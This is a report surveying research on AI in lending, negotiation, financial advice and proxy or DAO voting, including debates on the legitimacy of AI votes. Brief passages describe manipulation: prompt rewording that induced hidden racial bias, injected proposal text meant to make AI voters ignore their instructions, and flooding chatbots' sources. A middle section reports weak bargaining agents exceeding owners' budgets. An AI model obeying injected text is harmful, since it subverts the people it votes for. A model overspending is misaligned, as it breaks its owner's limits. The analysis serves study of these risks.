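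A model can also treat applicants unequally in the reasons it gives for refusing them. In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, Mistral 7B refused applicants from minority neighbourhoods at nearly the same rate as others, so an inspector who compared only approval rates would have passed it. But when it refused both versions of an application, it usually listed more faults for the one from the minority neighbourhood, which left that applicant with more to fix before reapplying. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably help, and they widened the gap in how often models gave "Other" as a reason, which is hard to contest. We therefore can't assume that "use no bias", which worked on GPT-4 Turbo, will work on other models.

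A model can approve Black and white applicants at equal rates and still be sensitive to race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in having a typically Black or a typically white name. Approval rates were equal, but the numbers representing the two versions inside the model grew further apart at almost every stage of the calculation. By adding this difference at a sensitive stage, the researchers could in some cases reverse nearly all the decisions. Pushing applications with white names towards the pattern for Black names had much more effect than the reverse.

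They used pushes between 5 and 40 times the average difference, far more than a name produces by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemma discriminates in ordinary use. In a more practical test, another language model repeatedly reworded the prompt and found versions that made Gemma significantly biased against Black names without openly asking for bias. A lender that edits its prompt after passing an audit should therefore run the audit again. It should also check repayments by group, as Coots and colleagues did, because swapping names won't reveal a proxy that nobody thought to change.

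### When a strong agent meets a weak one

Even if the agents have no bias, some customers might be able to afford better ones than others. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that this differs from earlier technological divides because agents can compete directly with each other on their owners' behalf. People may differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. The experiments so far mostly concern agent quality.

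Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and homes, using real retail prices. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other. The researchers then compared weaker agents with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, in the 39 negotiations where every pairing they studied reached a deal. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than they would have with the strong one, and sellers received 6.9% to 14.1% less. On a $30,000 car, the largest differences would be about $630 for the buyer and $4,200 for the seller.

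Weak agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its owner's budget in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the stronger models mostly stayed below 3%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so owners with the least to spend faced the greatest risk of overspending.

All these models are now old, and the negotiations involved no real customers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got $100 and a Claude agent that bought and sold for them without consulting them. The company ran four versions of the market. In two, everyone had Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more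 on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices, so people couldn't make up for a weaker model that way.

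Participants exchanged goods based on the results of one of the all-Opus markets, so nobody actually lost money to a stronger agent. People might also look more closely at a loss of $4,000 on a car. But they would need to know what a better agent would have got to recognise it as a loss, and outside an experiment they have no way to find out.

Unlike someone haggling over a bike, an investor placing a small order on an exchange gets roughly the same price as anyone else, so a weak agent mainly harms its owner by choosing poor investments. Investors as a whole can't beat the market, so if strong agents beat it, other investors must fall behind. A saver can largely stay out of that contest by holding a cheap fund that tracks the whole market, but someone whose agent is negotiating a car loan has no equivalent option.

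### Advice for people who never had an adviser

Human financial advice is costly and goes disproportionately to the wealthy, as Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) note. Without an AI adviser, most other people would realistically have no adviser. In the survey behind *AI Financial Advice*, 48% of respondents had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

The study simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. Almost all of them would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and nearly all would own shares, mostly through diversified funds. In reality, many of the people surveyed had saved little at any age. Nobody knows how many would follow the advice for decades, but even partial success would be valuable.

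The gains would be unequal. Prompts from people who had never used AI for financial advice led to about $100,000 (5.7%) less wealth at 60 than prompts from people who had, mainly because the model advised them to save less. Prompts from people who got at least one question wrong on a short test of financial knowledge led to $46,000 less. Still, a person who builds up savings with mediocre advice is better off than one who never starts, and doesn't make anyone else poorer. The case for wider access to advice is therefore strong even when its quality varies.

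The case is weaker for bargaining, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A weak agent might still be better than none for someone who would otherwise face a company's agent alone. Neither bargaining experiment tested this, because every participant had an agent.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing inequalities between people, and suggests that agents could reduce the power of online platforms over their users. It mentions two remedies others have proposed: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials could backfire, because large companies will probably have the best agents, and a customer with a weak one might be unable to deal with those companies at all.

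A baseline looks more promising, at least for advice. When *AI Financial Advice* replaced people's own prompts with a structured one that set out their full circumstances, the advice handled job loss and retirement better. A broker could collect the same details with a short questionnaire, so good advice would depend less on knowing what to type. Since people don't notice when they have a weak agent, a broker that reserves its best model for larger accounts should at least tell its other customers.

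## How well does a model vote on someone else's behalf?

Suppose a carmaker's shareholders are voting on whether it should publish a yearly report on its factories' emissions. A pension fund that owns some of the shares has a written policy of supporting such reports unless the company already publishes one, and this company doesn't. The report would probably lower the share price a little, and most other shareholders will vote no. A teacher whose savings are in the fund would vote yes if asked.

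Voting the fund's shares against the report is the right choice for a system meant to raise the company's value or match the majority, but the wrong one for a system meant to follow the fund's policy or vote as the teacher would. Researchers have tested models on all four jobs, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. Even a perfect score would leave open whether the model has the authority to vote.

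### Following a written policy

The most obvious job for a model at a large fund manager is to apply a voting policy to thousands of ballots, and JPMorgan's Proxy IQ may do some of this. Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, tested how well a model could do this job with the published guidelines of ISS, the largest proxy adviser. For each of 4,566 shareholder proposals at American companies from 2009 to 2021, they gave Meta's open model Llama 3.3 the proposal, the sponsor's arguments for it, the board's arguments against it, and the relevant ISS guideline. The model had to answer "for" or "against" without explanation, and its answer matched ISS's actual recommendation 75% of the time.

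That sounds respectable, but ISS recommended voting for 80.3% of these proposals, so a program that always answered "for" would have beaten the model.

The guidelines also seem to have helped less than the headline figures suggest. Without them, the model matched ISS on 71.7% of proposals, but that figure comes from a larger set of 5,185, which includes 619 proposals that no ISS guideline covered. The model did badly on those, matching ISS only 43% of the time. Subtracting them gives a fairer comparison:

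| The same 4,566 proposals | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Both for | 3,285 | 3,127 |
| Both against | 169 | 299 |
| ISS for, model against | 383 | 541 |
| ISS against, model for | 729 | 599 |
| Agreement | 75.6% | 75.0% |

With the guidelines, the model matched 33% of ISS's "against" recommendations, up from 19% without them, but it also opposed more proposals that ISS supported, so overall agreement didn't improve. Guidelines made far more difference to Qwen3-Next, a newer model from Alibaba, whose agreement with ISS rose from 32% to 66%. The samples differed, but not enough to explain a gain that large. Qwen3-Next still did worse than Llama, so a fund can't assume that a newer model will apply its policy better.

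Agreement with ISS also doesn't quite measure how well a model follows ISS's policy, because ISS doesn't always follow it. In 2011, ISS supported only 59% of the proposals that its guidelines required it to support without exception. A model that followed those guidelines exactly would have been marked wrong on the rest. From 2013 to 2021, when ISS mostly kept to guidelines of this type, the model agreed with ISS on all 73 proposals that the guidelines covered.

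Agreement was much lower, between 58% and 70% a year over the same period, on proposals that ISS had promised to judge "case by case". One such guideline, on how long executives must keep their shares, lists factors such as "problematic pay practices" without specifying how much each one counts, so two careful readers could reach opposite answers. A fund that gives a model a policy like this leaves much of the decision to the model. Case-by-case guidelines made up about 15% of the guidelines ISS applied in 2010 and 45% in 2021.

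### Using the model to check the adviser

Lee and Souther were more interested in checking ISS than in replacing it. ISS sells consulting to companies and also advises those companies' investors on how to vote, though it says a firewall separates the two businesses. It doesn't disclose its consulting clients, so outsiders can't compare how it treats clients and non-clients, but they can check its advice indirectly against that of a model with no clients.

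The researchers found 507 proposals at companies that had disclosed hiring an outside governance consultant. The model supported and ISS opposed 19.9% of these, compared with 12.3% at other companies. Boards nearly always oppose shareholder proposals, so ISS sided with management more often than the model did when applying ISS's guidelines. A gap of about 7 percentage points remained after the researchers accounted for differences between companies and types of proposal.

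The researchers explicitly do not conclude that companies are buying favourable recommendations. Companies rarely name the consultant, who may have no connection with ISS. A company that hires one may also legitimately argue its case better or give ISS useful information. When the researchers used Glass Lewis's guidelines and recommendations instead, the gap almost disappeared after the same adjustments. In a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, they describe the model as a benchmark and not a replacement for proxy advisers. That seems right, since the model disagrees with ISS on a quarter of all proposals. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of anything, though a pattern across hundreds of them is a reason to ask ISS for its client list.

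### Raising the company's value

A fund could instead ask which result would make the company worth more. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model built for this purpose. The model combines three machine-learning methods to predict the abnormal return, which is how much the share price moves over the three days around the vote beyond what general market movements would explain. Its inputs are the type of sponsor, the proposal's broad topic, and facts about the company such as its profits, debts and analysts' ratings. It is not a chatbot and doesn't read the arguments.

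The difficulty is that a proposal either passes or fails, so nobody can observe how the market would have reacted to the other result. The researchers therefore trained one version of the model on proposals that passed and another on proposals that failed, and ran both versions on each new proposal. If $\hat r_{\text{pass}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{fail}}$ are the two predicted returns, the rule is

$$\text{vote for the proposal if } \hat r_{\text{pass}} > \hat r_{\text{fail}}$$

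Suppose the model predicts that the share price will fall 0.2% if the proposal passes and 0.9% if it fails. It then recommends voting for the proposal, because the predicted loss is smaller.

The researchers tested the recommendations on votes from 2020 to 2024 by comparing actual returns when the result matched the model's recommendation with returns when it didn't. They concentrated on close votes because when everyone expects a proposal to pass, the share price already reflects that before the vote. Also, whether a proposal gets 49% or 51% is largely luck, so companies just above and just below the threshold should be otherwise similar.

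| Votes included | Number of votes | Extra return when the result matched the model |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2.5 points of a majority | 181 | 1.51 points |
| Within 5 points | 388 | 0.97 points |
| Within 7.5 points | 615 | 0.93 points |
| Within 10 points | 816 | 0.76 points |
| Within 20 points, after adjustments | 2,053 | 0.47 points |

Results that matched the model had an average advantage of about one percentage point across the tests, or $100 million for a company worth $10 billion. Results that matched the recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis had no significant advantage, although the researchers had to infer many of those recommendations from funds' voting records. Companies where the result matched the model also had faster growth in sales and profit margins the following year.

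The largest gain comes from only 181 votes, and the gain in the widest group is small enough to be due to chance. A fund doesn't know beforehand which votes will be close. When another model was trained to predict this, the narrower groups of predicted close votes still showed gains of between 0.56 and 1.40 points.

A bigger weakness is that the model has little information about each proposal. It sorts them into seven topics, one of which covers all environmental, social and related questions. If one shareholder asks the carmaker to cut its emissions and another asks it to abandon its emissions target, the model will normally give both the same recommendation.

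The model also supported only 22% of the proposals within 20 points of a majority, and opposed about two-thirds of the directors whose elections were that close, nearly all of whom won. A fund can't use the share-price reactions to isolated defeats to predict what would happen if several large investors followed the model and hundreds of directors lost their seats in the same spring.

Even a model that predicted prices perfectly would vote correctly only for someone who wanted the highest price. Bakker and colleagues say they are offering a benchmark for what other goals cost, not advice on how to vote. The teacher might accept a slightly lower return for the emissions report. A fund that owns shares in the whole market could disagree with the model for purely financial reasons, because the fund may be no richer if a carmaker gains 1% by passing costs on to other companies.

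The choice of goal can matter more than the quality of the model. Using ISS's guidelines, Llama supported 82% of the shareholder proposals it assessed, while the value model supported 12% of those in its sample. The samples cover different years, and the second contains only fairly close votes, but a fund that bought either product as an "AI proxy adviser" without asking about its goal could end up casting votes it didn't expect.

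### Matching the group's decision

Members of a DAO may not have a written policy, and some would be content with a delegate that votes as the community would. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent built on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs. The agent gathered each proposal's text, forum comments, similar past votes and market data. The researchers told it to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth, but scored it mainly on whether its choice matched the final result.

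In one evaluation, a language model voted with the winning side 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human who had voted at least five times. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of work on AI agents and blockchains, calls this the most systematic evaluation to date and says the results suggest that language models can already approximate the typical voter.

But most of these votes were easy to predict. On average, the winning option received 94% of the voting power. If a DAO approves 95 of 100 proposals, a program that always votes yes will match the result 95% of the time. A member who studies every proposal and objects to ten that pass will match it at most 90% of the time, though she may be the only person who noticed what was wrong with those ten.

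Lopsided votes are normal in DAOs. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analysed 127,281 proposals on Snapshot, the main platform for such votes, and found that options expressing approval received about 80% of the voting power. It also cites a study in which proposals at Compound, a lending project, received 88.6% of the votes on average. One likely reason is that members discuss ideas on a forum and drop the unpopular ones before a formal vote.

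The vote of a proposal's author predicts the result even better. Balietti and colleagues found that the option the author chose received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar option. Where they could separate the author's tokens from those of other voters, the author's tokens accounted for about a third of this advantage and other voters' tokens for the rest. An agent that copied the author would probably match most results, but it would be useless as an independent check on the author.

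Proposals that divide members are a more informative test. In 156 of the DAO-AI proposals, the winning option had no more than 60% of the voting power, and the agent matched the result on 54.2% of these. For simple for-or-against votes the figure was 58.1%, not much better than tossing a coin. The agent's lead over human voters also nearly vanished when votes were weighted by tokens, with the agent scoring 91.2% and human voters 90.8%.

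In the contested votes, "matching the group" could also mean two things: agreeing with most voters or agreeing with most of the voting power. On average, 67% of the people who voted agreed with the agent, but they held only 45% of the voting power. So the agent was closer to most members than to the large holders who often decide the result. Someone who thinks a DAO should represent its members equally could count that in the agent's favour, but it lowered the agent's score.

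Access to the running tally made little difference to the agent's performance, since it still matched 91.7% of results when it had to decide at the start of voting. A stronger objection than the tally is that agreeing with the result doesn't show good judgement. Capponi and colleagues found that the token price rose after 46% to 52% of the decisions the agent backed, except in one small category where it rose after 32%. It rose after 46% to 48% of the decisions the DAOs actually made. The researchers describe the agent's choices as economically valid, but choosing at random would have done about as well.

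*QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) is a newer study that tested stronger models on a smaller sample. Three OpenAI models scored 102 past proposals from PowerDAO against a fixed list of weighted criteria. The model the paper calls GPT-4-mini agreed with the DAO's decisions 66.7% of the time, GPT-5-mini 54.9% and GPT-5 52%. PowerDAO had approved 70 of the proposals, so always voting yes would have agreed 68.6% of the time, more often than any of the three models.

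GPT-5 scored lowest because it was strict. It approved 27 proposals, only three of which the DAO had rejected. Jansen and Verdot argue that this caution may be valuable, and they treat approving a proposal that the DAO rejected as ten times as bad as rejecting one that it approved. On that scale GPT-5 gets 76 penalty points and GPT-4-mini gets 214, but a program that rejected everything would get only 70. GPT-5 may still have been right to reject some of the 46 proposals that the DAO approved, but finding out would require tracking what happened to them.

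### Voting as the individual would

A teacher who wants the shares in her savings voted her way needs a model that can predict how she would vote, even when most people would vote differently. Researchers can test this by asking people about their views, withholding some answers from the model, and checking whether it predicts them.

In a 2024 paper, Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo tested how well language models could predict people's choices between policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They trained the models on some of each participant's choices, and the models correctly predicted between 69% and 76% of the choices held back for testing. The models did better than a rule that assumed everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate closest to their politics, so they had learned something about individuals beyond which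 side they were on. But they were significantly more accurate for liberal participants and for those with a university education.

An agent that misreads a quarter of a voter's wishes might be tolerable for minor questions, particularly if the voter would otherwise not vote. Accuracy that differs between groups is more worrying, because an agent that keeps misreading one group's wishes in the same direction can change the result of a vote.

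Such mistakes can be lopsided. For a study of Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, the civil-liberties organisation Liberties gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that fitted particular parties. The chatbots consistently recognised views that fitted Fidesz, then the governing party, but often misclassified views that fitted Tisza, its main challenger. ChatGPT gave percentage matches for many parties, including some that weren't standing, but never for Tisza. Half the time it directed people with Tisza's views to the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of winning seats. One possible cause is that the models' training data contained little about Tisza, which became a major party only in 2024. Liberties also found that the chatbots' matches were not reproducible and that neither system disclosed a clear method for making them.

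Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election in which five models responded to left-leaning views by recommending the Japanese Communist Party. Japan has several parties on the left, so many left-leaning voters would presumably have preferred a different one.

These two studies tested advice about parties, which a person can ignore, and not votes that a system cast for someone. But one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics, according to a survey described in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. If an agent voted for someone and mistook her for a communist, she would find out only by checking its record. The agent could reduce this risk by showing her how it would have voted on ten past questions, letting her correct it, and asking her whenever it was unsure.

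### What sways an AI voter

The researchers in Japan attributed the models' recommendations to the sources the models could access. This suggests that anyone who wants to win a vote could fill those sources with material favoring their side.

Kekst CNC's *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (2026) examines how this might work in fights for control of company boards, where an activist investor nominates candidates to run against the board's own. Kekst CNC sells communications advice to companies in these fights, and it developed the study's data with Five Blocks, which manages online reputations. Both firms would gain if companies believed they must learn to persuade chatbots.

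Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how they would vote in contests from 2023 to 2025. On average, the chatbots backed management 37% of the time. ISS had backed it 56% of the time and Glass Lewis 55%, and management won 59% of the contests. When the researchers repeated the same question at different times and places, at least one answer from the same chatbot changed in 38% of contests, so the vote of an investor who asks only once may depend partly on chance.

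Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, either directly or through automated websites that reprint them. Leading news outlets made up 6%. The chatbots almost never cited the long slide presentations that companies and activists prepare for investors. Estin and colleagues suggest studying whether companies should issue more press releases to "flood the zone". If that works, the side that publishes more would gain votes even without a better case.

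Well over half of the chatbots' responses cited a matching recommendation from ISS or Glass Lewis, which was the most common reason given. So an investor who replaces the proxy advisers with a chatbot may still be following their advice indirectly. The chatbot's recommendations would also reflect any bias in that advice, including the possible influence of consultants that Lee and Souther were trying to detect.

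These findings call for caution. The researchers questioned the chatbots after the contests were over, so the chatbots could have found the outcomes online. The sources a chatbot cites also may not have determined its answer, since the reasons a model gives are often inaccurate. A better test would rerun each question with the press releases removed and count how many votes changed.

Restricting what the model reads would only partly help. Lee and Souther gave Llama only the guideline and the arguments in the company's official documents, not press releases. Even then, doubling the length of a sponsor's text was associated with a 9-point higher chance that the model would support the proposal. The figure for ISS was about 6 points. Longer texts may contain better arguments, so this doesn't prove that padding works. DAO agents may be easier to influence. The DAO-AI agent counted the positive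 and negative comments on each proposal's forum page, and a proposer with a few spare accounts could write those comments in an afternoon.

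## Does an accurate AI vote count as a legitimate one?

If a man fills in his neighbour's ballot without asking her, correctly guessing how she would vote doesn't justify it, because the vote was hers to cast. A collective decision is legitimate when the people it binds have good reason to accept it even if they wanted something else. That depends partly on who had the authority to vote and whether the losing side had a fair chance to influence the result, and an accuracy score measures neither.

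Permission makes a big difference, because an AI agent that votes with its user's consent is acting like a proxy or a DAO delegate rather than stealing a ballot. It is less clear what the other voters can reasonably object to when they lose.

### How few people vote

The main argument for AI voting is that most people who could vote don't. In *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2024) found that a small group of large voters controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions made by decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). *Toward Web 4.0*, which cites the study, says this group was the top tenth of voters and that participation averaged 6.3%. In a DAO of 1,000 members, that would mean 63 people voting, with about six of them holding three-quarters of the voting power.

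Turnout figures vary with what researchers count. *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025) counts members who vote or submit a proposal on the blockchain at least once, and reports a median rate of 4.16%. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) measures voting power instead, and reports an average of about 64% for a group of DAOs on the Internet Computer platform. Both figures could describe the same DAO. If one member with 640 of a DAO's 1,000 tokens votes and the other 99 members don't, turnout is 64% by tokens and 1% by members. The Internet Computer also lets members set their tokens to copy someone else's votes automatically, so some of that 64% may come from members who didn't read the proposals.

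Delegation to other people hasn't spread power widely either. In the 52 DAOs for which *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) has delegate data, the largest delegate typically held about 42% of the delegated voting power, and the ten largest held about 98%. In about two-thirds of the DAOs where the researchers could check, the largest delegate could alone meet the quorum, the minimum voting power that must take part for a vote to count. The researchers note that this doesn't show that anyone has captured these DAOs.

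AI agents let people vote with almost no effort, but whether they spread power depends on how the agents are set up. Suppose five large holders own 30 of a DAO's 100 tokens, and hundreds of small holders own the other 70 but usually vote with only 5 of them. The large holders then have 86% of the votes cast. If every small holder had a personal agent that voted as they wished, the large holders' share would fall to 30%. But if the small holders assigned their 65 idle tokens to one popular AI delegate, that delegate would decide every vote.

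Small shareholders are no more eager to vote than DAO members. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) reports that the fund manager Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a policy for voting their shares, and only 2% of those eligible joined. Not voting is sensible for a teacher whose pension includes $200 of a carmaker's shares, since her vote will almost never change the result. But when millions of people reason this way, fund managers and a few motivated investors decide for them.

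### An AI representative for each investor

Fulay's group, which includes the political theorist Hélène Landemore, proposes giving each investor in a fund an AI representative. The investor would answer questions about their background and views, some of them open-ended, and could update the answers later. A language model would then estimate the chance that this investor would support each proposal. The fund would add up the estimates, weighted by how much each person has invested:

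$$\text{estimated support}=\sum_i v_i\,\pi_i,\qquad v_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here $s_i$ is the amount investor *i* has put in, $v_i$ is that investor's share of the fund, and $\pi_i$ is the estimated chance that they would vote yes. The fund could split its votes in proportion to the result or cast them all with the majority. The researchers also leave open whether to round each person's estimate to a yes or a no before adding it up, which can matter a great deal. Take an invented fund with three investors:

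| Investment | Estimated chance of a yes | Support without rounding | Support with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 55% | 33% | 60% |
| $30,000 | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| $10,000 | 90% | 9% | 10% |
| Total | | 48% | 70% |

A fund that votes with the majority would oppose the proposal without rounding and support it with rounding, even though no investor's views have changed. The choice of whether to round is effectively an election rule, so the investors should have a say in it before the first vote.

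Fulay and colleagues list five criteria for a good system. It should reflect each investor's particular values and carry them into the vote accurately. It should use preferences as well considered as if the investor had studied the question. It should be affordable with millions of investors, and it should encourage them to learn about the companies they own. Vanguard's approach does poorly on the first criterion because investors must choose a ready-made package. A teacher who generally supports climate proposals but makes an exception for her husband's industry won't find a package with that exception.

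A system could meet all five criteria without anyone's permission. The researchers discuss permission separately, and say that people must be able to authorise a representative and hold it to account. They recommend telling investors how their representative voted and why, and letting them correct it. The stated reason may not reflect how the system decided, but an investor can still notice that the vote itself was wrong.

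Their warnings are substantial. A model may predict some groups' views better than others', and investors may stop paying attention once it votes for them. Many representatives could give the same answer and reinforce the majority view. It is also unclear who is legally responsible if a representative misstates an investor's wishes. But they are too generous in calling AI representatives "incorruptible", because a company can steer a model with one hidden instruction.

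The proposal may also run into the problem it is meant to solve, because someone who wouldn't pick a policy from Vanguard's list may not sit through an interview with an AI representative. A fund could enrol everyone automatically and guess their views from their age and address, but then it would be much like the man with his neighbour's ballot. Fund managers already vote these investors' shares without asking them, though, and an informed guess might be better than no information. If a fund does this, it should describe the result as the manager's own vote, based on an estimate of what investors want.

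### Following wishes or using judgement

Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who follows the wishes of the people they represent, and a trustee, who uses their own judgement about what is best. (A DAO "delegate" can be either.) Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament owed them his judgement and would betray them if he gave it up to follow their opinion.

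Fulay and colleagues describe their AI representatives as delegates and contrast them with investor assemblies, an idea from Luigi Zingales, Oliver Hart and Landemore. In an assembly, about 150 randomly chosen investors would discuss the trade-offs and draft guidelines for the fund's manager, acting more like trustees. But Fulay and colleagues also hope that models will eventually predict how an investor would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. A representative that acted on such predictions would also be close to a trustee.

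Suppose the teacher supports a proposal for a yearly emissions report, but her AI representative predicts that she would oppose it after a week of reading. Voting yes would follow her current wishes, but she may feel overruled if it votes no on the grounds that she would agree if she knew more. A human trustee can give the same reason, but voters can question him in public and replace him at the next election.

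The teacher can correct a delegate's mistake by saying what she wants, but nobody can ask a better-informed version of her, because that person doesn't exist. Researchers could pay a few hundred investors to study some proposals for a week and compare their votes with the model's predictions, but even if the predictions were accurate on average, the model could still be wrong about her. It would be safer for the representative to show her the argument it expects to change her mind and let her decide. Fulay and colleagues suggest researching a similar approach.

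### Buterin's stewards

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal AI agents that would vote in DAOs on their users' behalf. He thinks the basic difficulty is members' limited attention. They face thousands of decisions in many specialised areas, and handing all of these to a few delegates gives the delegates too much power. A personal agent would learn its user's preferences and vote on routine matters. It would consult the user on important questions when it was unsure how they would vote.

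A CoinDesk report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, calls these agents "stewards" and describes two other parts of the plan. Agents could bet on whether members would accept a proposal, with payouts for good bets. The bets are meant to filter out the low-quality proposals that generative AI makes easy to write. Privacy technology would let agents assess sensitive material, such as job applications, without publishing it on a blockchain.

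Asking the user is a good safeguard if the steward can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it handles 300 proposals a year, would misjudge 30 of them, and refers 20 to its user. If its uncertainty estimates were no better than chance, those 20 would include only about two of the 30 mistakes. A steward can also be confident and wrong, particularly about a user with unusual views. A fixed rule would help, such as requiring the steward to ask about any proposal to spend more than 1% of the treasury or to change the voting rules.

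Buterin had earlier objected to letting an AI allocate funding, as reported in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"*. He argued that applicants would add text designed to make the AI ignore its instructions and pay them, and he preferred a system with human jurors. The two positions are compatible, since an attacker who fools one steward gains only one person's votes. But if 900 members' stewards run on the same model, one carefully worded proposal might fool most of them.

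### Leaving the vote with a person

*Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch, accepts Buterin's diagnosis but argues that people should cast the votes themselves. It pitches BeTrueCore, an unbuilt system in which AI agents could read material but never vote. Encryption would hide each person's choice, and nobody would see the running totals until the system revealed the result at 8 p.m., so members couldn't follow the crowd or give in to pressure.

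Secrecy is a reasonable aim, because in a DAO with public votes, an employee may hesitate to oppose a proposal from the person who pays her. A steward that voted publicly on her behalf would expose her in the same way. But under BeTrueCore, each participant would make seven decisions a day, which could take an hour or two, and hardly anyone who now ignores a monthly vote will do that. The system would also weight votes by the quality of each person's past "ethical judgments", so whoever defined quality would have great power over the results.

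People could have an AI read proposals and still vote themselves, with or without this system. An agent could summarise ten proposals, point out the two that conflict with what its user has said, and leave the voting to her. She keeps the authority as long as she doesn't simply approve everything the agent suggests.

### A constitution that members can read

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider reaches a more favourable view of AI with some reluctance. He used to think online communities needed to be built on software that always gives the same output for the same input, because otherwise power shifts to whoever runs the servers. At Social.coop, for example, a social network that its members govern, the technical team is supposed to carry out the members' decisions but sometimes does so very slowly or not at all.

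Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) built on fixed software have suffered from hacking and from people who exploit the letter of the rules. Schneider therefore suggests giving each community an AI agent with administrator powers and a constitution written in ordinary language. The constitution could set exact rules, such as the majority needed to amend it, and describe the community's values. It could let a supermajority override the agent, or require the agent to leave every decision to a named person.

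Members of a gardening forum could read a rule like "remove advertisements, but let people mention their own nurseries when someone asks" and argue about whether to change it. That gives them more control than they would have with code they can't read. They still wouldn't know why the agent removed a particular post, but they could check the removal against the rule and restore the post if the rule allowed it.

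Schneider was partly inspired by the nearly 30,000-word constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. A forum whose agent runs on Claude would therefore have two constitutions, and its members could amend only their own. Schneider acknowledges that models bring biases from their training and hopes that a well-written constitution could compensate for them, but he doesn't report testing this. He also cites research by his colleagues at Metagov, a group that studies online governance, which suggests that AI may simply replace the work of governing with the work of managing bots.

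### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher raises a more basic objection to algocracy, his term for government organised around algorithms. He argues that the people affected by public decisions must be able to take part in them and understand the grounds for them, even if the procedure reliably produces good results. Opaque algorithms threaten both. People who judge legitimacy by results alone would accept replacing human decision-makers with a system that decides better. Danaher considers resisting such systems and finding ways to keep people involved, but doubts that either would work without giving up other things people value.

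He modeled his argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Even if some people do know better, others may reasonably refuse their authority because they can't confirm who the experts are. Similarly, a DAO member might accept that an AI agent chose well on 90% of past proposals and still object to obeying it, particularly if she disagrees with the developer about what counted as a good choice.

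Danaher was writing about public authorities, and his argument, like Vredenburgh's, is weaker where people can leave, as most DAO members can. It also matters which part of the procedure is opaque. Nobody knows exactly why 500 human members voted as they did, but anyone can follow the rule that the side with more tokens wins. If stewards cast ordinary ballots on a public ledger, members can still count them, and each user can check her own. In the system that Fulay and colleagues propose, the fund calculates a total from its own estimates of people's votes. Investors could recount the vote only if the fund recorded each person's estimated vote and let them inspect the records.

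### Less discussion and less attention

Voting is usually the last stage of a longer process. A shareholder may withdraw a proposal for an emissions report after the company offers to publish a shorter one, and an objection on a DAO's forum may lead a proposer to halve a budget. If members leave everything to their stewards, fewer members will be there to suggest such compromises. Fulay and colleagues concede that their system only adds up separate preferences, and that nobody knows whether models could reproduce what a group would conclude after discussion. They think the system may work best as a complement to investor assemblies.

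Handing votes to a better-informed voter can also make a group less accurate. If 101 members each have a 60% chance of choosing the better of two options, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all give their votes to an agent that is right 90% of the time, the group will be right only 90% of the time, because other people's votes no longer cancel out the agent's mistakes. Real voters share sources and misconceptions, so a real majority's advantage over the agent would be smaller.

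*Toward Web 4.0* describes experiments on liquid democracy, a system in which people can vote directly or delegate their votes to someone else. The human participants delegated two to three times as often as theory predicted, and did worse than when everyone voted. The survey also cites theoretical work with more favourable results under realistic patterns of delegation. None of this work directly tests AI agents, which people might be more tempted to rely on because they are always available.

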